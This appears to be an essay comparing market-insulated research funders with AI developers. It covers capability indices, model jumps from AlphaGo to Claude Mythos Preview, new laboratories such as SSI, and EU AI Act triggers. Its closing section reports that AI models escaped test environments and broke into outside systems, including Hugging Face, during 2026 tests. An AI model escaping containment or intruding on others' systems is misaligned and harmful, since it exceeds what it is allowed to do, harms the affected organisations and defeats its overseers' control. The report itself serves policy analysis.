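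Suppose, with invented numbers, that the first stage of a project costs 10 and shows whether the idea is good. The second stage costs 20, after which a good project is worth 100 and a bad one nothing. For a project with a 20 per cent chance of being good, the expected result is:

with stopping: 0.2 × (100 − 20) − 10 = +6

without stopping: 0.2 × 100 − 10 − 20 = −10

A funder who can stop bad projects should accept any project with more than a 12.5 per cent chance of success, while one who can't stop them needs 30 per cent. A careful funder who can't refuse more money later is therefore more conservative at the start.

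Screening in advance does least harm when experts can judge a proposal from what they already know. That may be why the Soviet system coped better with missiles than with consumer products, since engineers understood the physics of missiles but nobody could consult the products' users. Britain and France, which had soft budgets and did not screen, approved Concorde against economic advice and then could not stop it.

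### Protecting people while stopping projects

The two theories are compatible, because a funder can keep a researcher while dropping a project. Manso wants a funder to promise that it will not dismiss someone who fails, while Qian and Xu think the trouble starts when a funder cannot end a failing project. HHMI described its policy as supporting "people, not projects", which let its scientists abandon a failing line of work without losing their laboratories. It also limited its protection for people, ending about 39 per cent of the appointments in the study within two terms.

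Bell Laboratories, the research arm of the American telephone company AT&T, combined protection and selection in a similar way. AT&T had a monopoly over most of the country's telephone service, and regulators allowed it to recover research costs through telephone charges. Bell scientists could therefore spend years on work with no product in sight. They invented the transistor in 1947 and a practical silicon solar cell in 1954, and one of them, Claude Shannon, published his mathematical theory of communication in 1948.

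The scientists at Bell Labs did not have to please customers, but they had to convince colleagues who understood the work. They also had a difficult practical problem to work on, because the telephone network depended on vacuum tubes that burned out and mechanical switches that wore out. The laboratory's managers hoped that research on solids would lead to something better. Bell Labs could also abandon a project after decades of work, as it did in the 1970s when glass fibre turned out to be better than the hollow metal pipes it had been developing to carry large numbers of calls.

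But technical merit does not guarantee demand. When AT&T launched the Picturephone, a video telephone, in 1970, hardly anyone wanted it. Bell Labs also had an enormous income and could hire many of the best scientists in the country, and there is no similar laboratory without a monopoly to compare it with. It therefore illustrates well how insulation can work, but provides much weaker evidence of the effect than the HHMI study.

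The insulation that seems to help is therefore quite narrow. Capable people get several years in which a failure will not end their careers, but someone who understands the project and has no stake in continuing it can still stop it. A budget that renews automatically provides the time but usually removes this check. Private investors can provide both, as they seem to in booms.

### Whether citations measure leaps

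Highly cited papers are far more common than leaps. The 73 HHMI scientists published an average of 21 papers each in the top 1 per cent by citations over their careers, or about 1,500 in total, while AI Impacts found only ten events in history that caused large robust discontinuities. Nobel prizes are closer to leaps in rarity, but each group had only one winner at the time of the study, which is too few to compare.

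Citation counts also miss some leaps. Bernstein counted only the citations a patent received in the year it was approved and the next three years, so an invention that took ten years to find a use would look ordinary. Wartime physicists could not openly cite work on the bomb. Papers in crowded fields collect citations easily because many people can cite them, whereas large jumps tend to occur in measures that few people were trying to improve. Capecchi's method transformed genetics but might not count as a discontinuity, because it was the first of its kind and had no earlier trend to depart from.

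The studies may nonetheless understate the effect on very rare successes. In both the HHMI and the start-up data, protection made both bad and good outcomes more common, as would happen if people took bigger risks. Widening a bell curve by 10 per cent makes a one-in-a-hundred success 1.7 times as common, but a one-in-a-million success nearly eight times as common. If leaps are the extreme end of ordinary research, a modest increase in risk-taking could produce many more of them.

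That calculation assumes that a leap is an unusually lucky result of the same process that produces ordinary papers and patents. This assumption fits Capecchi's experiment better than the atomic bomb. To build the bomb, the government constructed several enormous plants to reach a threshold that physicists had already identified. The results of giving a few dozen biologists longer grants are weak evidence of what happens when a single funder spends a thousand times as much on one goal.

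## The largest measured jumps in AI and the companies that made them

A few AI developers now spend billions of dollars on a single goal, and researchers have scored most of the models they have released since 2023. The record covers only a few years, but it is much more detailed than any available for ships or explosives. It shows how big each jump was and whether the company behind it had customers at the time.

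### How the index works

A single test of AI models goes out of date quickly, because once the best models get nearly everything right it can no longer tell them apart. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), published by the research organisation Epoch AI, combines about 50 tests, or benchmarks, into one scale. Epoch's researchers give each model a capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a steepness α. They then look for the values that best reproduce the scores the models actually got:

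expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 per cent on it. If α is 1, a model two units above the difficulty should score 88 per cent and a model one unit below it 27 per cent, so two models with those scores would be three units apart. Because many models have been tested on overlapping sets of benchmarks, the calculation can also compare two models with no benchmark in common. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from 2025, at 150. It describes the scale as linear, so a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150.

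In *General capability*, Lewis (2026) argues that no scale of AI capability has equal steps. The spacing of ECI scores comes from Epoch's assumption that every benchmark follows the same S-shaped curve, only shifted or stretched. Without that assumption, the data show which model is better but not by how much. Lewis compares the index to IQ, where nobody can say whether going from 85 to 100 is the same gain in intelligence as going from 130 to 145.

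His most striking example uses another measure, the *time horizon* published by the research organisation METR. This is the length of task, in human working time, that a model has a 50% chance of completing. Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 293 minutes, and its successor, Claude Opus 4.6, had one of 719. If every extra minute counted equally, that one update would have been a bigger advance than all earlier progress in AI. On Epoch's index, the same update gained five points, or about four months of progress at the recent rate.

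Lewis's objection makes the size of any jump on the index uncertain. It does not affect the order of the models, so it does not affect how long each one stayed in first place.

### AlphaGo

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program made by the London laboratory DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, by four games to one. Google, which had bought DeepMind two years earlier, shielded it from the market. DeepMind's revenue came almost entirely from other Google companies, and it lost roughly £100 million in 2016.

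AlphaGo's famous victory may not have been much of a jump. In his 2021 debate with Yudkowsky, Christiano said that Go programs had been improving by about one stone a year since 1980. A stone is a handicap of one extra move for the weaker player. The best programs had reached the level of a strong amateur by 2012. Going by DeepMind's figures, Christiano put the first AlphaGo four or five stones above them about four years later, which is close to the earlier rate, and one of those stones was due to greater computing power during play.

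Yudkowsky thought that going from strong amateur to top professional at Go in four years was an enormous leap. He suspected that somebody had chosen stones as the measure in hindsight because they made the result look predictable. Christiano replied that the graph he was using dated from 2014.

The jump is clearer in the versions that followed. Christiano put the strongest, which DeepMind described in 2017, about 3,200 points above the best program of 2012 on the Elo scale, where a lead of 200 points means winning about three games in four. Programs had been gaining some 200 points a year:

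progress made = 3,200 / 200 = 16 years' worth

size of jump = 16 − 5 = 11 years

At least two of those years came from better hardware, and ratings based on a program's games against itself tend to exaggerate differences. Christiano's final guess was about ten years, which is on the edge of what AI Impacts calls a moderate jump. Lewis considers Elo a much sounder scale than the others, at least for games, because a given difference in rating always means the same change in the odds of winning.

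Few people had worked seriously on Go programs before DeepMind, as Christiano assumes in his explanation of AlphaGo. No customers were waiting for a better program either. Google's money could explain the jump whether or not insulation from the market also made DeepMind's researchers bolder.

### GPT-4

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, three months before ChatGPT gave the company a mass market. Press reports from 2023 put its 2022 revenue at about $28 million and its loss at about $540 million. Microsoft and other investors covered the loss. They hoped for a return, although OpenAI had capped how much they could earn and a non-profit controlled the company. Customers therefore had little power to stop the work by refusing to buy, but investors could have refused to fund the next stage.

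Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* extends the index back to 2021. It gives GPT-4 a score of 125.8 and the best earlier model, OpenAI's own GPT-3.5, a score of 118.6. Epoch dates GPT-3.5 to March 2022, a year before GPT-4's release. The best score was rising by about 8.3 points a year, so GPT-4's 7.2-point gain did not put it ahead of the trend.

That estimate is shaky because the trend includes GPT-4 itself and the early scores are very uncertain. Epoch AI's 90 per cent range is 104 to 122 for GPT-3.5 and 115 to 133 for GPT-4. A later Epoch analysis fits a line to the leading models from GPT-4 to early 2025, leaving out the reasoning models that began to appear in 2024. GPT-4 is about three points above this line, equal to six months of progress.

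GPT-4's time in first place was more unusual. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that GPT-4 led the index for roughly a year, while the next longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in February 2024 by only 0.3 points.

The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* suggests that GPT-4 led for so long because it was an outlier and because competition was weaker then. If GPT-4 was only about six months ahead of trend, slow rivals must account for much of the year. The best score by another company's model in 2023 was 121, for Anthropic's Claude Instant, and Google's PaLM 2 scored 115. Even OpenAI didn't beat the original GPT-4 until April 2024. Many of its rivals probably began spending heavily only after ChatGPT showed there was a market, and a new model takes many months to build.

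### Claude Mythos Preview

By the time Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, AI had become a large business. Epoch AI's *2025 impact report* (2026) puts the combined revenues of AI companies in 2025 at tens of billions of dollars. Anthropic's sales were running at more than $10 billion a year. The company still needed investors to pay for computing power, but it depended far more on customers than DeepMind had in 2016 or OpenAI in 2022.

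Anthropic calculates its own version of the index, which includes some internal tests. In its model card for Claude Opus 4.7, it reported that its leading models up to Opus 4.6 had improved by about 13.6 points a year and that Mythos Preview was about 5.8 points above that trend. At that rate, 5.8 points is about five months of improvement.

This figure measures Anthropic's improvement over its own earlier models, not its lead over the industry. Epoch's public table has no score for Mythos Preview. In that table, Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June, is only half a point above the trend for all companies' leading reasoning models, which equals about two weeks of progress. Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic announced nine days after Mythos Preview, was only about one point above Anthropic's old trend. Anthropic also tested whether Mythos Preview marked the start of a faster trend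 and found a speed-up of 1.9 to 4.3 times, depending on where it assumed the change had begun.

The jump was larger in computer security. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about 15 security benchmarks and found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90 per cent range of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Most of these benchmarks test whether a model can write an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of a known weakness in a program.

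It is less clear how much better Mythos Preview was at finding weaknesses. Anthropic considered the model too dangerous for general release and gave it to selected organisations through Project Glasswing to help them secure important software. Epoch AI found that 21 notable organisations disclosed around 1,500 serious vulnerabilities in June 2026, more than 3.5 times the monthly record before Mythos. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for using its models, so some of the increase may have come from people looking harder. The maintainers of curl, which is heavily audited software, had already checked their code with other AI tools. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in it and raised four false alarms.

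Commercial discipline did not prevent this jump, and Anthropic then chose to keep the product from most of its customers.

### Months beside centuries

The table below also includes o1, the reasoning model that OpenAI released in December 2024. The figure for o1 is its distance above the line through the leading models without reasoning.

| System | Distance ahead of trend | Who was paying |
|---|---|---|
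| DeepMind's strongest Go program, 2017 | About 10 years | Google |
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 0 to 6 months | Mostly investors |
| o1, December 2024 | About 16 months | Customers and investors |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | About 5 months, or 7 in security | Customers and investors |

None of these comes close to the jumps of more than a century on AI Impacts' list. However, large jumps are harder to make in a field that moves this fast when they are measured in years of earlier progress. The leading reasoning models have gained about 14 points a year, so a ten-year jump would take 140 points and a hundred-year jump 1,400. Scores in Epoch's table range from 54 to 162, so even a jump from the lowest to the highest, 108 points, would not count as moderate at the recent rate.

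The standard also makes it hard to compare the four systems with one another. The gap between DeepMind's ten years and Anthropic's five months is so large partly because Go programs had been improving slowly. A few months of progress in AI can also make a large practical difference. When Epoch launched the index, a gain of five points corresponded to roughly a doubling of METR's time horizon, so Mythos Preview might handle tasks a little over twice as long as a model on Anthropic's trend would.

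### Who set the records

Epoch's analysis, which uses data from 1 September 2026, lists 23 models that set a record when they were released. Eighteen of them led overall, and the other five led only among models without reasoning, because a reasoning model had already scored higher.

| Company | All 23 entries | Overall leaders |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 14 | 13 |
| Google DeepMind | 5 | 2 |
| Anthropic | 4 | 3 |

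The same companies have stayed in front with more recent releases. Artificial Analysis (2026), a testing firm with its own index, found in September that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra matched Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at about 40 per cent of the cost per task.

All three companies now have paying customers and strong rivals. However, Google's other businesses can cover Google DeepMind's losses, and OpenAI and Anthropic have relied on investors. It is too early to say whether those investors are disciplined or mistaken. GPT-4 is the only record clearly set by a developer with few customers.

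The choice of measure affects this count, as it did the count of historical jumps, but here it favours companies. Epoch looks for benchmarks that are economically valuable and widely used, and a system that excels at one specialised task may score badly on its index. AlphaGo would not register at all. Because the index measures general-purpose models, the companies that sell them can be expected to lead it.

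Insulated developers have also made few attempts at this scale. The Technology Innovation Institute, which the government of Abu Dhabi funds, released Falcon-180B in September 2023. It scored about 112, compared with 126 for GPT-4. One weak result from a developer with far less computing power is little evidence of what a state could do with a budget like OpenAI's. Having customers doesn't guarantee a leading model either. In August 2026 the best models from Moonshot, Alibaba, xAI and Meta were still about four to six months behind the leader.

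### Smaller steps at a faster pace

Progress seems to have become smoother as AI companies gained revenue and rivals. The Decoder reported in July 2026 that the top position had changed 17 times since Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4, and that models held it for a median of about seven weeks. In about half of those changes, a company replaced its own model. Each of the 13 leading reasoning models in Epoch's analysis was within two months of the trend line on its release date. Among the earlier models, GPT-4 was six months ahead of its line and Claude 3 Opus was five months behind.

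Much of that improvement comes from the steeper trend, since the same gap in points now equals fewer months. Measured in points, the largest distance from the trend line fell only from about three to about two.

Frequent releases also make progress look smoother. Lewis imagines a company with a vastly better model that could release it all at once or in a hundred small upgrades. The first would look like a leap and the second like steady progress, although the discovery would be the same. Competition encourages early release, so it could smooth the public record without changing progress inside the laboratories. The size of Mythos Preview's jump also depended on which version was measured. An early internal version was close to GPT-5.5 on Epoch's security index, while the much stronger version Anthropic gave its partners produced the seven-month jump.

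The biggest change since 2023 was the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI released the first two, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024. The smaller one scored 6.6 points more than the previous leader, and the full o1 added another six in December. No later model has beaten the previous record by more than 3.2 points. The leading score also began to rise faster, by 14 points a year instead of six.

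It is uncertain when progress sped up. Epoch AI's earlier analysis dated the change to April 2024, five months before the first reasoning models, with a 90 per cent range ending that August. But its method forced the old and new trend lines to meet, so a sudden jump in September would have made the speed-up appear earlier. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) also allowed for a jump. On three of its four measures, a one-off jump followed by progress two to three times as fast as before fit the data best.

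Lewis thinks the tests may explain some of the speed-up. Many new benchmarks appeared in 2024, most of them in mathematics, programming and multi-step problems, where reasoning models are strongest. The new benchmarks were also about 1.5 times as steep as the older ones on average, so the same improvement in a model raised its score more. Epoch's fourth measure, a set of unusual machine-learning problems on which models get five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. Epoch suggests that developers had not trained their models for such conditions, while Lewis considers the result consistent with his explanation. Under either explanation, the speed-up may not extend much beyond problems whose answers a computer can check.

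If the index is roughly right, o1 was the largest jump by a single general-purpose model since GPT-4. OpenAI was a substantial business when it developed o1. Press reports put its 2024 revenue at about $3.7 billion and its loss at about $5 billion. The field was crowded, and customers cared about what the model could do. That makes o1 the closest AI has come to a case that would count against Christiano, though 16 months is a very small jump by historical standards, and Google DeepMind overtook o1 in just over three months.

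The faster pace had a larger effect than o1 or any other single model. Extending the old trend to June 2026 gives a score of about 144. Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 that month, which the old trend would have taken almost three more years to reach.

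## AI developers that do not depend on sales

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have set every record on Epoch AI's index since 2023, and all three now have customers. Several other developers could work for years without selling anything, because investors, a hedge fund, a controlling founder or a government funds them. The companies with customers also train some models that no customer will use. If insulation from the market produces leaps, the next one is more likely to come from these developers or from models that aren't meant for customers.

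### Laboratories with nothing to sell

Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) in June 2024 with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. Its only planned product is a superintelligence, an AI that surpasses human intelligence. SSI promises on its website that its safety, security and progress are all "insulated from short-term commercial pressures". GZERO Media's *What is “safe” superintelligence?* quotes Sutskever describing the work as "fully insulated" from the demands of a complicated product and from a "competitive rat race".

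Hetzner (2024) pointed out that the founders of Safe Superintelligence (SSI) had not explained how they would pay the bills or earn their investors a return. So far, investors have paid the bills in advance. *When Will Safe Superintelligence Release a Model?*, by the forecasting company FutureSearch, lists investments of $1 billion in September 2024, $2 billion in April 2025 at a valuation of $32 billion, and $5 billion from the chip designer Nvidia in July 2026. According to *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (Dina, 2026), neither company disclosed the size of Nvidia's investment, so the $5 billion figure rests on press reports. SSI has about 50 employees, so the $8 billion total comes to about $160 million per employee.

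SSI expects the Nvidia deal to give it ten times as much computing power within a year. Outsiders cannot tell how the company will use that power. By mid-November 2026 it had gone 29 months without releasing a model, a product or a paper, and FutureSearch (2026) gave it a 5 per cent chance of showing anything by the end of the year. An investor had predicted a launch in August, but none followed.

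SSI does not depend on customers, but it does depend on investors, who expect a profit and may turn out to be mistaken. Like the biologists whom the Howard Hughes Medical Institute supported, it has several years of funding and no product to deliver in the meantime. Nvidia, one of its funders, may also understand the work, since it said it invested after getting rare access to SSI's closely guarded research (NVIDIA, 2026). But Nvidia also makes the computers that SSI will use, so it is not a disinterested judge.

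Having no product also does not protect SSI from rivals who want its staff. Meta tried to buy the company in 2025. Sutskever refused, but Gross left to join Meta's own superintelligence laboratory.

FutureSearch's *The Neolabs Are a Bet Against Superintelligence* compares SSI with other new research companies. The table gives its middle forecast of their computing power at the end of 2028, in gigawatts of electricity.

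| Laboratory and leader | Approach | Raised | Models released by October 2026 | Forecast power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSI, Ilya Sutskever | Secret | $8 billion | None | 0.29 GW |
| Thinking Machines, Mira Murati | Models that customers can adapt | Over $2 billion | Inkling and Inkling-Small | 0.9 GW |
| Reflection AI, Misha Laskin | Models that anyone can download | $4.6 billion | Beam 1.0 | 0.12 GW |
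| Ineffable Intelligence, David Silver | Learning from experience instead of human data | $1.1 billion | None | 0.16 GW |
| AMI Labs, Yann LeCun | Models of how the world behaves, not just of language | $1 billion | None | 0.03 GW |

Some of these companies are less financially secure than the sums they have raised suggest. Reflection rents computing power for $150 million a month, on a lease that either side can end with 90 days' notice. All the money it has raised would cover about 31 months of that rent if none of it went to salaries.

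### What Thinking Machines delivered

Thinking Machines is an example of a well-funded newcomer whose work outsiders can test. Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, founded it in February 2025 and raised about $2 billion within five months. The company has sold a service for adapting models since October 2025, so it is less insulated from customers than SSI. But its investors have little formal control, because Murati has a deciding vote on the board and the founders' shares carry 100 times as many votes as ordinary ones.

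In July 2026 the company released Inkling, its first large model. Artificial Analysis ranked it thirteenth of roughly a hundred models. FutureSearch (2026) reports that Inkling scored 25 on the firm's revised index in October, while the top five models scored between 54 and 58. One of the best open-weight models (models that anyone can download) scored 46. Inkling-Small, which is little more than a quarter of Inkling's size, scored 26.

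Much of Inkling's design was not new. Thinking Machines based the model's structure on DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, and trained it partly on text generated by another Chinese model, Kimi K2.5. Reflection's first model scored 30, only slightly better than Inkling.

These results suggest that a famous team with a few billion dollars cannot quickly catch up with familiar methods. They are weaker evidence about SSI, which has spent more than two years on what Nvidia calls a new research direction. Thinking Machines may also improve quickly. A small model it released in November rivals much larger ones at programming and using software tools, and Nvidia has agreed to help it deploy at least a gigawatt of new computers. FutureSearch still gives Thinking Machines only a 6 per cent chance of having a top-ten model before 2028.

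### A hedge fund's laboratory

DeepSeek, based in Hangzhou, China, grew out of High-Flyer, a hedge fund that uses computers to trade shares. Liang Wenfeng, who co-founded the fund, set up DeepSeek in 2023 and financed it with the fund's money. In an interview that year with the Chinese outlet 36Kr, he said that basic research offered a poor return and that it would be hard to find a commercial reason for the project. A year later he told 36Kr that DeepSeek set its prices a little above its costs, to avoid both losses and excessive profits. He had no plans to raise outside money, and said that his problem was getting advanced chips.

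Judging by these statements, Liang was nearly indifferent to the market, and High-Flyer shielded the laboratory from it. He had a reason to sound high-minded, because he was also recruiting young researchers. But DeepSeek gave away its best models, which is consistent with what he said.

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that matched OpenAI's o1 on several tests of mathematics and programming. OpenAI had released its first reasoning model only four months earlier. R1 was a remarkable achievement for a small laboratory, but OpenAI, a company with customers, had already made the leap to reasoning models.

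DeepSeek has since lost its lead among open-weight models. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) ranks Kimi K3.1 Pro first in December. Its developer, Moonshot, relies on outside investors. DeepSeek has more influence than its rank suggests, as Inkling's design shows, but it has not yet produced a model that put the whole field ahead of trend.

### Founders with most of the votes

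Mark Zuckerberg controls Meta because his shares carry ten votes each. In 2022, Meta's share price fell by almost two-thirds, partly because investors disliked his spending on virtual reality. Under pressure from shareholders, he cut 11,000 jobs that November, but they could not make him give up the project. The division that makes virtual-reality equipment lost $13.7 billion in 2022 and $16.1 billion in 2023.

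Meta's advertising income helps pay for Meta Superintelligence Labs, which Mark Zuckerberg set up in June 2025. Elon Musk has protected his AI company, xAI, by combining it with his other businesses. It merged with the social network X in March 2025, and his rocket company, SpaceX, acquired it in February 2026. Both founders can keep a project going long after other investors would have stopped it.

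Despite this freedom, both companies' best models were still months behind the leading ones in August 2026. SpaceX also owns the data centre that Reflection rents, so it is earning money from machines that xAI could have used. Musk's control evidently does not mean that every available computer is used to build a better model.

### Governments as builders, customers and investors

In November 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop AGI, but there is no public sign that the United States has started one. The government mostly works with companies instead. The Department of Energy's Genesis Mission, which began in November 2025, aims to speed up science by applying AI to the national laboratories' data. FutureSearch reports that the AI company Reflection has an agreement with Genesis, which covers 17 laboratories,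 and others for the Pentagon's classified networks. None of these agreements includes a price, so they may never bring in any money.

China has tried building models in a state-backed laboratory, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. In 2021 the academy announced Wu Dao 2.0, which had 1.75 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. That was ten times as many as OpenAI's GPT-3 and slightly more than Google's largest research model. But a larger model is not always better, and Chinese companies, not the academy, now make the country's best-known models.

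Other governments have bought small stakes in AI developers. Britain's Sovereign AI fund invested in Ineffable, which has no product, and Albania put $10 million into Thinking Machines. A minority stake lets a state share in the gains from a leap, but it does not give the developer the unlimited budget that the bomb project had.

Public sources cannot rule out a secret programme in either the United States or China. Such a programme would need many chips, a lot of electricity and some well-known researchers, and outsiders might notice any of these. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American papers on nuclear fission had stopped appearing and concluded that the Americans were working on a bomb.

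### Models that no customer uses

A commercial company can also insulate part of its work from the market, as AT&T did at Bell Laboratories. In May 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model disproved a conjecture of the mathematician Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points can lie exactly one unit apart. The Decoder reported that nine outside mathematicians verified the proof. GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026) describes OpenAI's claim that an internal model then disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major problem in topology, in papers dated 4 December.

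No customer had asked for either result. OpenAI's researchers could choose problems that were scientifically interesting, and they did not have to make the models cheap, fast or pleasant to use. Sutskever wanted the same freedom for SSI, but OpenAI's researchers also have far more computing power.

It is harder to say whether these models are leaps, because there is no earlier trend to compare with the first solution of a famous problem. OpenAI may sell a later version of the models, in which case they are early-stage products, insulated from the market only until release. OpenAI also gives up revenue during that time, because computers used for topology cannot serve paying customers at the same time.

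### What investors can still stop

A company can sell a great deal and still be shielded from the market, as OpenAI is. In the third quarter of 2026, it took in $10 billion and made an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026). Customers covered a little under half of its spending. They have some power over OpenAI, but investors decide whether it can continue at its present size.

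Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026, and its share price now shows every day how investors value it. It raised about $81 billion, as the Associated Press (2026) reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*. The shares fell below the offer price within a week and then recovered strongly. Anthropic sold only about 5 per cent of the company, so the buyers can't outvote the other shareholders. But a low share price would make it more expensive to raise money again and would reduce the value of employees' shares.

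Bernstein's study of companies that went public gives some reason to expect more cautious research at Anthropic. But few of those companies needed nearly as much capital as Anthropic, and he measured the decline he found over five years, so it is far too early to look for the effect.

The spending on data centres is harder to reverse. Five large technology companies have committed more than $3 trillion to future spending, according to a Bloomberg count in The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (2026). The total includes leases of up to 30 years and some items unrelated to AI. A long lease can make continuing look cheaper than stopping, as the Concorde treaty did for Britain and France. The companies differ from those governments in having shareholders who will bear any losses.

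For now, investors seem willing to fund both familiar and unusual approaches to AI. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf found that investors are more willing to fund risky start-ups in a boom, and SSI and Ineffable look like start-ups of this kind. If the boom ends before they have results to show, they will probably lose their insulation from the market.

### Could a small laboratory afford a leap?

The main objection to watching such laboratories is that *training compute*, the arithmetic operations used to train a model, is expensive. At OpenAI's third-quarter rate of spending, all the money SSI has raised would last about five weeks. FutureSearch argues that if transformative AI arrives as soon as the leading companies expect, it will come from those companies. FutureSearch adds that they also learn from millions of users, which a laboratory without a product can't do.

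FutureSearch also argues that anyone who invests in the new laboratories must expect today's methods to stall, but an investor could expect SSI to fail and still think its shares are cheap. A 5 per cent chance of owning a company worth $1 trillion is worth $50 billion, which is more than SSI's last known valuation.

Sutskever responds to the cost objection by arguing that the gap in research is smaller than the gap in spending. In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that much of his rivals' computing power goes to serving customers and developing product features. He also argued that scaling up known methods had dominated AI from about 2020 to 2025, and that progress would now depend more on new ideas, which researchers can often test on a small scale.

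AlexNet, an image-recognition system that Sutskever helped to build at the University of Toronto, is a good example of a large leap by a group with no customers. Its makers trained it in 2012 on two graphics cards designed for video games. In an annual contest, the best error rate had fallen from 28.2 to 25.8 per cent the year before, and AlexNet cut it to 15.3 per cent. That put it a little over three years ahead of the earlier rate of progress. But the field was also small, as Christiano would expect with a leap this large.

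How much better would a new method have to be today? Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimate that better methods halved the compute needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. The progress that a smaller laboratory needs in order to match a larger one is then:

months of progress = 8 × log₂(larger laboratory's compute / smaller laboratory's compute)

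FutureSearch expects OpenAI's data-centre project, Stargate, to approach ten gigawatts. The last row of the table assumes that OpenAI would use only a tenth of that capacity for comparable research, a share invented for the example.

| Comparison | Ratio of computing power | Progress needed |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines (0.9 GW) and all of Stargate (10 GW) | 11 | 28 months |
| SSI (0.29 GW) and all of Stargate (10 GW) | 34 | 41 months |
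| SSI (0.29 GW) and a tenth of Stargate (1 GW) | 3.4 | 14 months |

For comparison, o1 was about 16 months ahead of its trend, although that trend also included growth in computing power. SSI would therefore need a discovery about as important as o1 if Sutskever is right about research budgets, and a much more important one if he is wrong. Ho and colleagues give a range of 5 to 14 months for the eight-month estimate, so the figure in the last row could be anywhere from 9 to 25 months.

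DeepSeek's researchers put the cost of DeepSeek-V3's final training run at $5.6 million, excluding earlier experiments, staff and the purchase of the machines. Another company could not have built the model from scratch for that sum, though people usually cite DeepSeek as evidence that frontier training can be cheap. DeepSeek's work does show that careful engineering can make up for some lack of hardware.

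A cheaper method would give a small laboratory a lasting lead only if its rivals could not copy it. Those rivals have more computers to run it on, and even o1 did not lead for long. SSI's secrecy helps, because rivals can't study a model they have never seen. But its staff can leave, and to scale up it will have to show its research to more investors and suppliers.

The cost objection is therefore strong against a laboratory that uses familiar methods but much weaker against one looking for a new method. Insulation from the market could help researchers find such a method on a small scale. Turning that method into the best model in the world would still take billions of dollars, as SSI's deal with Nvidia suggests, so the laboratory would need a willing funder.

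### Which developers to watch

Each view of where leaps come from suggests a different group of AI developers as the likely source, and events in the next few years could count against each view.

| View | Developers to watch | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Progress follows money and customers | OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind | A newcomer matches their best models with a tenth of their compute |
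| A leap goes to whoever finds a secret | SSI, Ineffable, AMI Labs and research groups inside large companies | The next big jumps come from spending more on methods that everyone knows |
| Insulation itself makes leaps more likely | SSI and DeepSeek, and perhaps the internal models | Teams working on products find the next new method first, with no more money |
| A state can buy a leap once the target is clear | The American and Chinese governments | A well-funded state laboratory trains at full scale and still trails the companies |

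These tests will be hard to apply to SSI, because it may succeed or fail without telling anyone. FutureSearch's middle estimate is that SSI will have one of the world's leading models by April 2031, but its range runs from 2027 to 2039, and its August 2026 estimate put the date about two years earlier. It also gives a 42 per cent chance that SSI will show the public nothing before the end of 2028, so continued silence would be weak evidence of failure. New money from investors who had seen the research and do not sell computers would be a better sign of progress, though such investors can still be wrong, as the shareholders of the *Great Eastern* were after studying its plans.

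## How oversight could reach a developer that sells nothing

Safe Superintelligence (SSI) could train one of the world's most capable models without any legal duty to publish a plan for keeping it safe. Many AI rules take effect when a developer releases a product or its revenue passes a certain figure. These are good signs that an ordinary company's models matter, but a developer funded by investors, a patron or a state may have powerful models and no product or revenue.

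### The European market trigger

The European Union's AI Act has special rules for developers who place a general-purpose model, one that can do many kinds of task, on the EU market. The Act defines "placing on the market" as the "first making available" of the model in the EU (artificialintelligenceact.eu), and a free release counts as much as a paid one. If training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, regulators presume that the model poses a systemic risk (PPC Land, 2025), and its developer must evaluate it, reduce the risks and report serious incidents.

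The Act also exempts AI that developers make and use "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". Another exemption, which the safety organisation Apollo Research quotes, covers "any research, testing or development activity" before a model reaches the market or goes into service.

The exemption for testing came into dispute in 2026. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic and Google later reported that their own models had entered outside organisations' systems during tests. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) quotes OpenAI's finding that an "internal-only research model" had the largest confirmed role in the Hugging Face break-in.

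The European Commission told Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, that a developer's duties run "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, told Soares that the EU's AI Act is product legislation and that experts disagree on how it applies to models still in testing. 黃俊凱 (2026) reports, in *彭博：AI測試駭入外部 歐盟擬正式查兩家*, that the Irish lawyer Barry Scannell said the Act clearly does not apply to development and testing. An unnamed Commission official agreed that the Commission would not enforce the rules during testing, but said they applied once a model escaped and affected the EU market, where Hugging Face has customers.

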